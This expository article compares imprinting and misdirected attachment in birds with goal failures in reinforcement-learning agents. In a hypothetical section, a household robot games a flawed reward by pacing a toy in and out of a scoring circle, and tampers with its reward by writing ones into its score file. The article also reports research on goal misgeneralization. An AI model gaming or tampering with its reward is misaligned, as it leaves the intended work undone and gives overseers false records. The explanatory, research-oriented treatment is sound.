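# Misdirected attachment in animals and artificial learning agents

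## Imprinting, attachment and reward in outline

Misdirected attachment is a lasting bond to something other than the parent, offspring or companion that such a bond normally serves. The standard example comes from the greylag geese that the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz (1903–1989) raised by hand in the 1930s. Goslings that met a human before they met a goose followed Lorenz on land and swam after him in the Danube. Computer programs that learn from reward can go wrong in a seemingly similar way. Engineers train a program to bring about one thing, and it ends up working towards another that happened to occur alongside it in training. Comparing the two cases requires terms that apply to both goslings and programs without attributing feelings to either. The basic term is *care*, a lasting disposition to seek, protect or promote something for its own sake.

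### Lorenz's goslings

Lorenz described how the bond forms in *The Companion in the Bird's World*, the 1937 English summary of a paper he had published in German two years earlier. A newly hatched greylag gosling looks up and greets almost any sound or movement. If the source then moves away, the gosling runs after it. After that first greeting, it is extremely hard to make the gosling follow anything else. Lorenz believed reports that goslings had followed boats, probably because someone had driven off the parents at just the wrong moment.

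Four things that normally go together can be distinguished here. The first is what starts the learning, a moving, sounding object at the right time. The second is the *teaching signal*, the internal signal that changes what the learner cares about. Lorenz could not observe it, but he inferred an inborn filter in the bird, tuned to a few features of the object, and compared it to a lock that only certain keys open. The third is the *target*, what the learner comes to care about, which for these goslings was human beings. The fourth is the *intended target*, what the learner was supposed to care about by some stated standard. For a gosling, the standard is usually evolutionary function, which picks out the parent goose; for a machine, it is the designer's aim. When a goose hatches her own brood, she is the moving object, she triggers the signal, and the goslings come to follow her. She is also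 the parent that following evolved to keep them near. If a man takes her place, the goslings come to follow him, but the intended target is still the parent goose.

Lorenz warned against confusing the "biological end" of an instinctive act with the purpose the animal pursues. The psychologist William James had already made this point in *What Is An Instinct?* (1887), using the example of a broody hen. She sits on her eggs because she finds a nestful of eggs irresistible, and she needs no idea of chicks to do so. James wrote that an instinctive act "is done for its own sake exclusively." An animal's care can therefore serve a function that the animal does not have in mind.

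Lorenz's 1937 paper, which reports what he did with particular birds, is better evidence than his stories about Martina, his most famous goose. Martina hatched in his home in 1935, slept in his bedroom, mated with a gander and flew off in 1937. *My goose child Martina* (2011), a historical essay, traces how Lorenz kept rewriting the story of her life for decades, for readers who included zoologists, National Socialist psychologists and the general public.

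### From Spalding to Bowlby

Lorenz gave the phenomenon its English name, but the British naturalist Douglas Spalding had described it about sixty years earlier. *Instinct, with Original Observations on Young Animals* (Spalding, 1902, first printed in Macmillan's Magazine in 1873) reports on more than fifty chicks that he took from under the hen while they were still in the egg. The chicks followed any moving object as soon as they could walk. When guided by sight alone, they were no more likely to follow a hen than a duck or a person. But nine chicks that had spent a day or two in a dark flannel bag all ran to a box in which a hen was calling, though they had never seen or heard one. Spalding concluded that chicks have an instinct to follow and that hearing attaches them to the right object without any prior experience.

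Spalding also noticed that timing mattered. One chick would not stay with its mother when it was returned to her at ten days old. She tried to entice it, but it kept leaving her for the house or any person in sight, although Spalding's household beat it back with a small branch dozens of times. Three others, whose eyes were covered with hoods until they were nearly four days old, fled from him and beat against the window when the hoods came off. He believed they would have run to him if the hoods had come off a day earlier. Three birds is a small sample, and he inferred this from what other chicks had done, but later work supported the general idea.

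Researchers now call this learning *filial imprinting*, the rapid early learning by which a young animal comes to recognise and follow a particular object, usually its mother. According to McCabe (2019), in *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, it is easiest to see in birds that can walk soon after hatching, and mere exposure to the object is enough to produce it. It happens most readily within a *sensitive period*, a stage of life that favours a given kind of learning. For imprinting, this period typically lasts several days around hatching, though its length varies considerably. Imprinting can itself end the period, because a chick that has learned one object starts to avoid unfamiliar ones. Young birds also have *predispositions*, unlearned preferences that steer their early attention. Behroozi, Lorenzi and colleagues (2024), in *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks*,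 list several in domestic chicks, including preferences for the colour red, things that move by themselves and face-like patterns.

Lorenz argued that imprinting differs in kind from ordinary learning by association. He thought it was irreversible and could determine the object of behaviour that would not appear for months. His example was a brood of Muscovy ducks that hatched under greylag geese, left them in the seventh week and then kept company with their own species. When the only male in the brood began to court ten months later, he pursued geese. McCabe reviews experiments that count against irreversibility, in which chicks shifted their preference to a second object after long exposure to it, although the preference for the first object tended to return.

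The British psychiatrist John Bowlby carried these ideas over to children. In the 1950s, most of his colleagues called a child's relation to its mother "dependency" and supposed that it arose because she fed the child. Bowlby (1988), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, a short memoir about his 1958 paper, recalled that the children he saw did not fit that account. Small children who had to leave their families for a strange place went through protest, then despair, then detachment. He began reading ethology, the biological study of behaviour, after hearing that Lorenz's goslings bonded with parents who did not feed them. He came to believe that babies are born with responses (sucking, clinging, following, crying and smiling) that keep them close to a familiar mother figure. Clinicians received the idea coolly at first. By his own account, Bowlby took from the geese the possibility of a bond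 without food, which is a much weaker claim than that infants imprint as goslings do.

The term *attachment* replaced dependency. It means a lasting bond to a particular individual or object, shown by seeking it, distress without it and comfort near it. In *Object Relations, Dependency, and Attachment* (1969), the psychologist Mary Ainsworth argued that dependency is seeking help or attention from whoever will give it, whereas attachment is to a specific individual. So a child may depend on a nurse but be attached to its mother. By this standard, imprinting and attachment differ even in birds, since Lorenz held that imprinting directs a bird to a species and that the bird learns to recognise an individual separately. McCabe, however, says imprinting can establish a bond with an individual adult.

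### Learning from reward

In *reinforcement learning*, a program, the *agent*, acts in an environment such as a game, a simulated house or a conversation. After an action, or at the end of a long run of actions, a separate procedure computes a number, the *reward*. The designers write that procedure to produce a high number when things have gone as they want. The agent's *policy* is the rule that determines what it does based on what it observes. In current systems, the policy is a neural network with many adjustable numbers. A training algorithm adjusts those numbers so that actions that preceded more reward than usual become more likely in similar circumstances.

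Reward often arrives late. A chess program may be rewarded only when the game ends, and the algorithm must then determine which of forty moves to strengthen. *Credit assignment* is the process that determines which preceding events or features gain value when reward arrives. Many agents also learn a *value function*, an estimate of how much reward a situation leads to, which lets the algorithm strengthen a move as soon as it produces a more promising position. Credit can still go to an irrelevant feature if that feature was present every time the agent succeeded, because the rewards alone do not distinguish it from the cause of the success.

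An agent's *training distribution* is the range of situations it meets in training and how often it meets each one. Training compares policies only by how well they do on this distribution. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two versions of a network can score equally well on the training data and behave quite differently in new situations. Which version training produces depends on the learning method's built-in biases and on chance, for example the random numbers the network started with.

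In training, reward is a number that an algorithm uses to change the agent. A dog breeder's preferences shape a line of dogs in somewhat the same way, and no dog needs to know them. The word "reward" is misleading because it suggests a treat that the agent is after. An agent need not receive its reward as an input, represent it or want it, and after training it may run without any reward.

An agent may fail to pursue its reward even when it can observe it. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order in a simulated three-dimensional world by following an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following and accumulated negative reward, although its observations included its past reward. An agent trained on reward could still come to represent reward and seek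 it, but the training does not guarantee this.

The four-way distinction carries over to such agents with one adjustment. The teaching signal is the reward as it enters the training algorithm. It is triggered by an event that the *reward source* registers. The reward source is the thing or process in the world that delivers reward, such as a feeder, a button or a grading program. A gosling's teaching signal arises in its own brain, from detectors that evolution shaped, whereas engineers build the agent's teaching signal, which is usually outside the policy it changes.

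### Three ways to fail at fetching a toy

Suppose engineers train a household robot to bring a child its toy. The reward is 1 when the child is holding its own toy and 0 otherwise. In every training house, the toy is a red rabbit, and nothing else in the house is red.

The robot then goes to a new house, where the child's toy is a grey elephant and a red oven glove hangs in the kitchen. It opens the kitchen door, steers round the table and brings the child the glove. This is *goal misgeneralization*, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in new situations by a system whose training reward was correct. Redness was a *proxy*, a feature that accompanied the intended target during learning but need not accompany it elsewhere. Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the system is capable of the intended task in the new setting and its behaviour there fits some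 other goal. They do not require the system to represent or desire that goal. When they turned the sphere-visiting agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place, which they classed as a loss of capability. If the robot spun in the hallway because the carpet was unfamiliar, that would also be a loss of capability.

*Specification gaming* means scoring well on a flawed reward. For example, the engineers might want the robot to hand the toy rabbit to the child, but find that hands are hard to detect and instead give a reward of 1 each time the toy comes within a metre of the child. The robot can then score well by carrying the rabbit in and out of that circle all afternoon, without ever letting the child hold it. The grading program works exactly as the engineers wrote it, but it rewards the wrong thing.

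In *reward tampering*, the agent changes the process that produces or records reward instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. For example, if the correct rule is restored but the grading program writes its scores to a file that the robot can reach, the robot can tamper with its reward by opening the file and entering a row of ones while the toy is still under the sofa.

The quickest way to tell these cases apart is to look at the score. Delivering the oven glove would score 0 under the engineers' training rule. Pacing in and out of the circle scores high under a bad rule that nobody has altered. Editing the file produces a high score because the robot has changed the record. A robot that held a photograph of the child and its rabbit in front of the grader's camera would be a borderline case. It would leave the program intact but corrupt its input, which could be called gaming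 or tampering. The categories can also overlap. A robot trained with a correct reward might come to care about the recorded score instead of the child having its toy, and edit the file for that reason.

### Separating what used to go together

Watching the robot in the training houses could not have shown what its goal was, because the toy and the red thing there were always the same object. To find out what a learner cares about, one has to separate the things that used to occur together and see which one it pursues.

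In 1936 Lorenz kept a gosling away from other geese for more than a week, until he was sure that it followed human beings, and then gave it to a turkey hen. The gosling soon used the hen for warmth in place of its electric heater, and for two weeks it went about with her as long as Lorenz was out of sight. Whenever he walked near the pair, it left the hen and followed him. As it needed less warmth, it abandoned her and waited around his front door for a human being to come out. Lorenz suspected that it had only ever stayed near the hen for warmth, which Ainsworth would call dependency rather than attachment.

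The procedure taught the bird very little, as any such test must. Lorenz walked past only three times, for about a minute each, so as not to train the gosling to follow him in particular. However, he tested only one bird, and he was both the lure and the judge of the result. Because the test separated people from the source of warmth, it can show which of these the gosling followed for its own sake. It cannot show whether the gosling distinguished Lorenz from other people, or whether it was responding to a human shape or a human voice, because the test did not separate these.

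An animal's attachment may also differ from one kind of behaviour to another, so a description of it needs to specify the activity. Lorenz's hand-reared greylags were devoted to him on land and water and indifferent to other geese. Once they were in the air behind another greylag, they stopped responding to him, because following in flight depends on a grey-and-black wing pattern that humans lack. A tame jackdaw of his directed most of its social behaviour at hooded crows, but it courted people and cared for a young jackdaw.

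Shah and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a program when they replaced the expert partner with a misleading one. The agent could no longer both follow its partner and visit the spheres in the right order, and it followed the partner. The test works for both geese and programs because it relies only on what the learner does, but the underlying mechanism differs. Reward changes a trained agent's policy, whereas two weeks of warmth from the turkey, which is about as close to reward as anything in the gosling's life, did not change its preference for people.

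## How a young bird selects the object it follows

Lorenz's test with the turkey hen showed that his gosling followed people, but did not show what it recognised in them. Later researchers studied that kind of question in domestic chicks, which they hatched in darkness so that they could control what each bird saw first. In the usual procedure (Bolhuis, 1991, *Mechanisms of avian imprinting*), a day-old chick spends an hour or two in front of a conspicuous object, returns to a dark incubator and later chooses between that object and a new one.

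This work led to the *two-process theory*. A predisposition first draws the chick towards things that look or move like animals, especially those with a head and neck. The chick then imprints on whatever it has approached, learning the features of that one object. In a farmyard, the predisposition brings the chick to a hen, and learning then attaches it to its own mother.

### The pull of a head and neck

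Bolhuis, Mark Johnson and the neuroscientist Gabriel Horn gave chicks a choice between a rotating stuffed jungle fowl, the wild form of the domestic hen, and a rotating red box. The chicks had never seen either object. Their only experience was two separate hours in a running wheel in the dark, at about a day old. Chicks tested two hours later had no preference, but chicks tested a day later preferred the fowl. Chicks that had not been in the wheel did not show this preference. Some kind of mild disturbance seems to bring it out, and a later experiment indicated that the disturbance has to come roughly 20 to 40 hours after hatching.

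Johnson and Horn then tested which parts of the model fowl attracted chicks. Chicks preferred an intact model only when the alternative had no recognisable piece of fowl left in it, such as a box with scraps of pelt stuck on it. They did not prefer a whole fowl to a head and neck, a stuffed duck, or even a stuffed polecat, which is a predator. Later work, which McCabe covers in his 2019 review, narrowed the attractive feature to the natural arrangement of the eyes and mouth. Things that speed up or slow down by themselves also attract chicks.

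A head and neck is therefore an imperfect proxy for the mother, because other animals have them too. McCabe (2026), in *Filial Imprinting*, suggests why such a coarse preference may be good enough. A mild stress such as being alone would bring out the preference, and because chickens live in groups, the nearest animal is likely to be another chicken. A preference for one particular hen could do harm if that hen were absent, and a brain that has never received visual input may be limited in how exact a preference it can develop. Species differ in how much they rely on learning. According to Bolhuis, Lorenz could not get newly hatched curlews to follow a human keeper, and supposed that they hatch with a more complete scheme of the right companion than greylag geese do.

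The predisposition and the learning seem to add together. When the same researchers trained some chicks on the fowl and others on the red box, both groups' preferences shifted towards the fowl over the following day, but the difference that training had produced between them stayed the same. The predisposition influences what a chick learns about mainly by influencing what it approaches. It does not restrict what the chick can learn, since chicks that had already developed the predisposition still learned the red box when the experimenters showed it to them.

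Drugs can impair either imprinting or the unlearned preference for the fowl while leaving the other intact. DSP4, a poison that acts on nerve cells that use noradrenaline, impairs imprinting at a dose that spares the preference. The anticonvulsant valproic acid impairs the preference but spares imprinting. Sgadò, Rosa-Salva and colleagues (2018), in *Embryonic Exposure to Valproic Acid Impairs Social Predispositions of Newly-Hatched Chicks*, injected it into eggs a week before hatching, then let the chicks run towards either a stuffed hen or a box covered with scrambled parts of a hen. Control chicks did 56.4% of their running towards the hen. Treated chicks did 46.6%, which did not differ reliably from chance. Yet after three days with a coloured shape on a screen, a second batch of treated chicks preferred that shape as strongly as controls did (67.5% against 63.5%). The unlearned preference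 was small even in control chicks, and three days of exposure could have hidden a modest slowing of learning. Even so, the opposite results with the two drugs are hard to explain by a single mechanism.

### Learning one object

Researchers often measure imprinting with a *preference score*, the percentage of a chick's total approach that is towards the familiar object rather than an unfamiliar one. A chick that approaches both equally scores 50, and one that approaches only the familiar object scores 100. The score depends on the unfamiliar object as well as on the training, so experimenters look for pairs of objects that chicks imprint on equally well. A common pair is a red box and a blue cylinder, each rotating and lit from inside.

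McCabe reports that when the objects are as vivid and different as these, 15 minutes of exposure produces a preference that lasts at least two days. An hour of exposure produces much the same average score. In one experiment, chicks spent either 15 minutes or an hour with the box or the cylinder while a recording of a hen's maternal call played. The next day, half of them spent 30 minutes in silence with the object they had not yet seen. This weakened the original preference in the 15-minute chicks but had no reliable effect on the one-hour chicks. Chicks with the same score can therefore differ in how easily exposure to another object weakens their preference.

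A box and a cylinder are much easier to tell apart than two hens. Still, after four 50-minute sessions with one stuffed jungle fowl, chicks preferred it to another with similar plumage. Bateson (2017), in *Imprinting and Attachment*, complains that the word "imprinting" suggests a single stamp, whereas a chick takes some time to learn to recognise a parent from many angles and distances. Under natural conditions, a chick may hardly start learning this on the first day, when it spends most of its time underneath the hen and apparently pays her little attention.

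Before chicks develop a firm preference for a familiar object, they pass through a stage in which they prefer to see a slightly different one. Jackson and Bateson exposed chicks to a red or a yellow stimulus and then let them press a pedal to see either colour. After 15 minutes of exposure, the chicks preferred the new colour. After 30 minutes this preference was weaker, and after an hour they chose the familiar colour.

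Bateson had already proposed a model that produces this passing preference from three quantities, each of which changes steadily with exposure:

- The familiar object becomes more attractive.
- Slight novelty also becomes more attractive, and for a time it overtakes the familiar object.
- The chick gets better at telling objects apart, so an object need differ less and less from the familiar one to count as slightly novel.

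When that difference reaches zero, slight novelty no longer exists for the chick, and its preference for the familiar object grows unopposed. Under the model, the more alike two objects are, the later the temporary preference should appear. As of McCabe's 2019 review, nobody had tested this rigorously, because it is hard to make objects that differ by suitable amounts.

A chick that has learned the front of its mother and then looks for something slightly different will often find another view of her, such as her back, and learn that too. It also tends to group together views that it sees in quick succession, so its attraction to novelty helps it recognise her. This attraction leads it to a second object only when an experimenter has put one there.

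### Sleep and the site of the memory

Much of this learning depends on the intermediate and medial mesopallium (IMM), a small region of the chick's forebrain. If experimenters remove it from both sides of the brain before training, chicks do not imprint and cannot learn to recognise an individual stuffed fowl. The experimenters detected no other effects on behaviour. Damage to the IMM also affects the two processes differently. It eliminated learned preferences for coloured boxes and cylinders but only partly reduced the preference for a stuffed fowl. This difference prompted the experiments that revealed the predisposition.

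Experimenters have produced a preference by stimulating the IMM electrically. They stimulated it for five hours in total, at 1.5 bursts of pulses a second in some chicks and 4.5 in others. When the chicks later had a choice between two lights flashing at those rates, they approached the one that matched their own stimulation. The same treatment in two visual areas of the forebrain had no such effect.

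A new memory is fragile for some hours, and sleep helps to preserve it. In an experiment that McCabe reviews, chicks spent two one-hour periods with the red box. Five hours after training began, half of them rested in darkness for six hours. The other half stood in a wheel that turned for one minute at a random time in every half-hour, which kept them from sleeping for long. The two groups then swapped conditions for another six hours. The chicks that rested first ended with an average preference score of 84.8. Those whose sleep was disturbed first averaged 56.2, which is not reliably different from no preference. The number of IMM neurons that responded to the box had roughly doubled in the first group but had returned to about its starting level in the second. Both groups went through the same disturbance, so its timing must have made the difference.

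A follow-up experiment makes it less likely that the wheel merely upset the chicks. During the first three hours of disturbance, some chicks received weak electrical stimulation through the skull at rhythms found in the sleeping brain. They later averaged 73.2, about the same as before the disturbance, while unstimulated chicks averaged 64.1.

If the right IMM is intact, another brain region also comes to hold the memory within a day and can then support recognition without the IMM. Behroozi and colleagues looked for that region by scanning the brains of awake chicks. In chicks that had spent two days with a red light, the sight of red activated a network that included the hippocampus and the medial striatum. In chicks that had spent two days with a blue light, the sight of red late in the scan activated the IMM and regions involved in social behaviour. The researchers inferred that these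 chicks had begun to imprint on red, which chicks naturally prefer. That is possible, but there were only eight such chicks, and in a separate choice test chicks with the same training did not prefer blue, so they may never have formed much of an attachment to it.

### Second attachments

A chick needs hours of exposure to learn an individual, which is evidence against the popular belief that hatchlings bond at first sight. The belief that they bond for life goes back to Lorenz's claim that imprinting is irreversible. This could mean that a bird will never accept a second object, or only that it will never forget the first. According to Bolhuis, experiments have shown that a bird can accept a second object, but they lend some support to the idea that it doesn't forget the first.

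Salzen and Meyer hung a coloured ball in each chick's home cage for three days, after which the chick preferred it to a ball of another colour. When they replaced it with the other ball for three days, the preference reversed. Cherfas and Scott found the same reversal, but when they isolated their chicks for the next three days, the original preference came back. The chicks might have forgotten both balls and returned to a colour they liked without any learning. To test this, Bolhuis and Bateson used two objects that differed in colour, shape and pattern, and varied which came first. After three days with each object in turn and three days with both together, the chicks again preferred the one they had met first. When the objects differed only in colour, the chicks showed little preference.

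Bateson proposed that a chick can store memories of many objects, but that these memories compete for a limited number of links to the system that controls approach. A memory that already has a link blocks others from using it. Links weaken when the chick does not use them, which can let the memory of a second object take over, and they recover with use. On this account, when a chick's preference reverses, a different memory guides its approach but the older memory remains, so a single test can miss an attachment that will later return.

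Most of this evidence concerns balls, boxes and cylinders. Chamberlain, Kacelnik and colleagues, in *A systematic review of methodologies for studying behavioral imprinting*, found that only 17 of 93 studies of filial imprinting had used live animals as the object. Boakes and Panter kept chicks with either a live hen or a toy windmill for two days and then with a moving cup for three. The windmill chicks became attached to the cup, but the hen chicks did not. When Kent moved chicks from one live hen to another, however, three days with the second hen reversed their preference, and four hours away from a familiar hen abolished it. Bolhuis attributes the difference to the predisposition, since a hen has a head and neck and a cup does not. On this account, becoming attached to the cup means overcoming both the chick's memory of the hen and its unlearned preference, while becoming attached to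 a second hen means overcoming only the memory.

The sensitive period is flexible within limits. It ends mainly because an imprinted chick avoids strange things, but Bateson notes that forced contact can wear down this avoidance until the chick forms a new preference. Moltz and Stettner kept ducklings responsive for longer by rearing them in diffuse light, where they had no patterns to become familiar with. Thyroid hormones play a critical part in the sensitive period, but injecting them does not extend it beyond about ten days after hatching.

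### Reward without food

Imprinting needs neither food nor warmth, but the sight of the object may itself be rewarding. In 1960 the psychologist Neil Peterson reported that ducklings learned to peck a key that brought the object they had imprinted on into view. His ducklings were already attached, so the object might have become rewarding only through imprinting. Bateson, however, describes chicks and wild mallard ducklings that came straight from a dark incubator and quickly learned to press a pedal that turned on a flashing, rotating light. Age and earlier experience affected this learning as they affect imprinting.

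In *A reinforcement model of imprinting* (1973), Howard Hoffman and Alan Ratner treated imprinting as classical conditioning, the kind of learning by which Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a signal for food. In their model, motion is the reward, as food was for the dogs, because it comforts a duckling from the start. The object's colour and shape are neutral at first, but they always appear together with the motion, so they come to comfort the duckling too. The duckling also grows more afraid of unfamiliar things as it gets older, which makes later attachments harder to form.

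In one experiment, young ducklings gave distress calls in front of an object when it was still but not when it moved. After they had spent time with the moving object, they stayed quiet even when it was still.

Bolhuis raises two difficulties with the model. First, several experimenters have found that birds imprint on objects that never move, so motion cannot be essential. Second, the model implies that showing a bird the motionless object by itself before training should slow learning, since the bird would discover that the colour and shape are not followed by motion. Doing so after training should make the attachment gradually fade. The available data confirmed neither prediction.

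A defender of the theory could reply that the whole object is rewarding and that motion is only part of what makes it so. Hoffman moved toward this view in a later summary, *Imprinting*, which proposed that an object's shape, texture or motion can comfort a young bird by releasing endorphins, the brain's own opiates, and that the object's neutral features acquire the same power through exposure. This version can explain attachment to stationary objects, but it is harder to test. If the bird always meets the neutral features together with the rewarding ones, nobody can measure the effect of the neutral features alone.

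De Vos and Bolhuis ran a different test of whether imprinting is a form of conditioning. In conditioning, an animal that already has one reliable signal for a reward learns little about a second signal that appears beside it. They housed chicks with two yellow or two red cylinders for six days, then gave all of them one yellow and one blue. The chicks that already knew yellow were slower to attach to the blue cylinder, as a conditioning theory would predict. But those chicks also still had a familiar object, which the others had lost, so they had less reason to approach a new one. It seems clear that the sight of an imprinted object rewards a bird's behaviour, but not that this reward creates the attachment.

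### Agents that imprint through curiosity

Artificial agents can develop a similar preference when rewarded only for seeking what they cannot predict. In *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents*, Lee, Wood and Wood (2021) placed simulated birds one at a time in a bare virtual chamber with a single moving object. Each agent received images from a camera on its head and could turn, stay still or move forwards and backwards. Its only reward came from its own prediction errors. One of its neural networks learned to predict how each action would change the camera's images, and the agent was rewarded in proportion to the network's error, minus a small penalty for moving. This method is known as *curiosity-driven learning*. Because the object moved at random, it was the hardest thing in the chamber to predict, and staying near it earned a high reward.

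After training, the researchers let each agent choose between the familiar object and one that differed in either colour or shape, with 35 trials for each comparison. The agents spent significantly more than half their time beside the familiar object, whichever object they had grown up with. In a related experiment, ten agents that had grown up together stayed close to each other in later tests. Their average distance from the nearest neighbour was 40% of what random placement would give, compared with 119% for agents that had grown up alone. *Imprinting in Autonomous Artificial Agents Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by the same researchers, presents agents of this kind as a model of how animals imprint.

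The agents preferred the familiar object, even though they had been rewarded for surprise, because the researchers switched off learning before the tests. During training, the agents had learned to approach the object because doing so exposed them to unpredictable sights. Fixing their networks preserved this habit after the reward stopped. Lee and colleagues point out that if learning had stayed on, the agents would have continued to seek unpredictable experiences, and a familiar object offers fewer and fewer of those.

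They compare this cut-off to the sensitive period in animals, but the two are only partly alike. A chick keeps learning after it imprints, and its preference lasts largely because it avoids strange objects, whereas the agent's preference lasts because the agent can no longer change. A machine can also be built to keep learning after it imprints. Blanchard and Cañamero (2005), in *From Imprinting to Adaptation*, designed a robot that first imprinted on a human caregiver and then kept adapting through reward.

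Even with learning switched off during testing, agents of this kind imprint much less reliably than chicks. Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, built virtual copies of chambers in which real chicks had spent their first week with one object on a screen. They trained 312 agents there, using three versions of the curiosity reward, and froze the networks before testing. Every chick imprinted, but only 37% of the agents did. Given a choice between the object and a blank screen, chicks spent 88% of their time by the object, while agents spent 59%. The best version of the reward produced 67% and the worst produced 50%, which is chance.

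Both chicks and agents had seen their object from only a narrow range of angles. In a harder test, Pak and colleagues showed it from new angles beside an unfamiliar object seen from the old angles, so that on most trials the wrong object looked more like the remembered image. 87% of the chicks still recognised their own object, but only 5% of the agents did, and 21% of the agents preferred the unfamiliar one. Those 21% had learned a particular pattern of pixels as a proxy for the object, and they followed that pattern when a different object matched it better. Pak and colleagues doubt that the visual networks caused the failure, because similar networks can learn to recognise objects from new angles in the same chambers. They suspect the parts of the agent that handle memory and decisions. The agents also differed widely from one another, despite having the same design and training in the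 same surroundings, whereas most of the chicks learned much the same thing.

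## How parents come to care for another's young

Parents can face a version of the chick's problem when they have to tell their own young from other animals' young. Some learn to do this from the first young they raise, which makes them vulnerable to brood parasites, birds that lay eggs in other birds' nests and leave the owners, the hosts, to bring up the chicks. A young cuckoo throws its nest-mates out and gets all the hosts' care, as Noh, Gloag and Langmore describe in *True recognition of nestlings by hosts selects for mimetic cuckoo chicks*. The intended target of that care, by the standard of evolutionary function, is the hosts' own offspring.

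Grim (2011) notes in *Ejecting chick cheats* that host species which sometimes reject cuckoo eggs very similar to their own will typically accept a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like their young.

### Why a host may do better not to learn

In 1993 Arnon Lotem, a zoologist at Tel Aviv University, proposed that hosts accept cuckoo chicks because learning to recognise their own would be too risky. A bird breeding for the first time has no earlier brood for comparison. If it learned what its young look like from whatever was in the nest, and a cuckoo had already thrown out everything else, it would learn to recognise the cuckoo as its own and reject its real chicks from then on. Lotem called this misimprinting, and in his model the harm it does to a host outweighs the benefit of learning correctly. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Soap opera in the marsh*, he assumed that the bird learns only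 once, in its first breeding season.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A bird breeds for three seasons, with a 20% chance each time that a cuckoo takes over the nest and destroys the brood. If the bird rejects the cuckoo, it can nest again that season and raise half a brood.

- A bird that accepts every chick raises a full brood in each season without a cuckoo, so it averages 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 broods.
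- A bird that learns from its first brood has an 80% chance of learning from its own chicks. It then raises that brood and averages 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.9 in each later season, or 2.8 altogether. In the other 20% of cases it learns from a cuckoo and never raises any young. Its overall average is 0.8 × 2.8 = 2.24 broods.

Learning yields 0.16 of a brood less than accepting everything. Let *p* be the chance of a cuckoo, *n* the number of seasons and *r* the share of a brood that a correct rejection recovers. Compared with accepting everything, misimprinting loses the bird *p*(1 − *p*)(*n* − 1) broods, which is the chance of a cuckoo in the first season times the number of its own broods that the bird can expect to reject later. Correct learning gains *r* times that loss. Here the loss is 0.32 and the gain is 0.16. If a cuckoo does any harm even when the bird rejects it, *r* is less than 1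 and learning does worse than accepting everything, whether cuckoos are common or rare.

The result depends much more on what the bird learns from. Learning would do better if cuckoos took over fewer than one in nine first nests but still 20% of later ones, or if every first nest contained something of the bird's own. In the second case, a bird with a cuckoo in its first nest would learn to accept both kinds, and the average would rise to 2.56. The argument therefore applies to chicks and not to eggs, since a clutch with a cuckoo's egg in it usually still contains some of the host's. Learning afresh each year would not help a cuckoo's host, since it would accept whatever sat alone in the nest and average 2.4, the same as a bird that had learned nothing. A bird born with accurate knowledge of its own chicks would do best, at 2.7.

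### Coots and the first chicks to hatch

Unlike cuckoo hosts, American coots, common marsh birds in North America, raise mixed broods. Coots lay eggs in each other's nests, so a host's chicks grow up alongside parasitic chicks of the same species. About half of a brood starves in a typical year, and Science News reports that one host chick dies for every parasitic chick that survives. Coot parents attack most of the parasitic chicks.

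Coot parents can use hatching order to tell which chicks are theirs. Coots lay in another coot's nest only when it already contains eggs, and the first eggs laid are the first to hatch. A clutch of about nine eggs hatches over three to ten days, and the first three chicks are typically the host's own.

Shizuka and Lyon (2010), in *Coots Use Hatch Order to Learn to Recognize and Reject Conspecific*, tested whether coot parents use the first chicks to hatch as a model for the rest. In British Columbia, they put eggs that were about to hatch in incubators, each in its own mesh pouch to track which egg every chick came from. They then tagged the chicks and returned them to the nests in a chosen order. Some parents received their own chicks on the first day, and others received another pair's. After that, each of the parents' own chicks arrived with a foreign chick of the same age. All the foreign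 chicks in a nest came from one clutch.

In both groups, chicks survived best if they had arrived on the first day or were siblings of chicks that had. Parents that started with foreign chicks favoured those chicks' siblings and drove off their own offspring. Age alone does not explain this, because the later arrivals came in pairs of the same age. The parents must have learned something that siblings share, though the researchers did not know whether it was a smell, a call or a feature of the plumage. When the first arrivals were one host chick and one foreign chick, the two kinds fared equally well, which suggests that the parents had no inborn preference for their own.

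Coots learn to recognize their chicks again every year, so a coot that learns the wrong chicks should make mistakes for one season instead of a lifetime. *How to learn to recognize conspecific brood parasitic offspring* (2020) found that this benefit does not fully explain why coots relearn each year. This later analysis used survival in the experimental broods, all from 2008, to estimate how much learning the wrong chicks reduces breeding success, and then compared several ways of learning mathematically. Mating systems and genetics probably matter too. For instance, a coot with a new mate might have chicks that do not resemble last year's.

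The coot experiment confirms that parents can misimprint, which Lotem had only assumed. It is weaker evidence that the risk of misimprinting stops cuckoo hosts from recognising chicks. It does suggest why these hosts could not learn to recognise their young from the first chicks to hatch, as coots do, since cuckoo chicks tend to hatch before the host's own.

### Hosts that throw cuckoos out

Some cuckoo hosts reject the chicks. Grim reviews two studies in which researchers filmed gerygones, small Australian warblers, grasping live little bronze-cuckoo hatchlings in their beaks and removing them from the nest. The samples were small, and in one study the birds sometimes made mistakes. Still, even a few cases refute the old belief that hosts always accept a foreign chick.

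Noh and colleagues found that large-billed gerygones judge a hatchling at least partly by how many down feathers it has, and that seeing adult cuckoos near the nest during laying also affects this judgment. They concluded that the birds have a largely innate template of their own chicks, which would protect them from misimprinting. But they based this conclusion partly on Lotem's argument that hosts would not benefit from learning such a template, so their findings are not an independent test of that argument. Grim had pointed out that the cuckoos in the earlier studies hatched shortly after the host's chicks, so the parents could have learned from their own young first, although he thought the exposure was probably too short.

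An innate template carries a different risk, because a parasite can evolve to match it. The number of down feathers on a chick is only a proxy for whether it is a gerygone, and little bronze-cuckoo chicks now look strikingly like their hosts' young.

Superb fairy-wrens fit Lotem's argument less well. Experienced females are more likely than first-time breeders to abandon a lone cuckoo chick and to keep a lone chick of their own. Breeding experience seems to improve their judgement, perhaps by refining a template they already have.

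Biologists also disagree about whether hosts need to learn to recognize their own eggs. Lotem, Nakamura and Zahavi (1992), in *Rejection of cuckoo eggs in relation to host age*, argued that some birds accept cuckoo eggs because they are new to breeding and have yet to learn what their own eggs look like. Grim objected that first-year breeders in many species reject foreign eggs, and that a female's age usually makes no difference. The later study *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs* found that older hosts discriminated more finely, as Lotem's view predicts. The answer may well vary between species.

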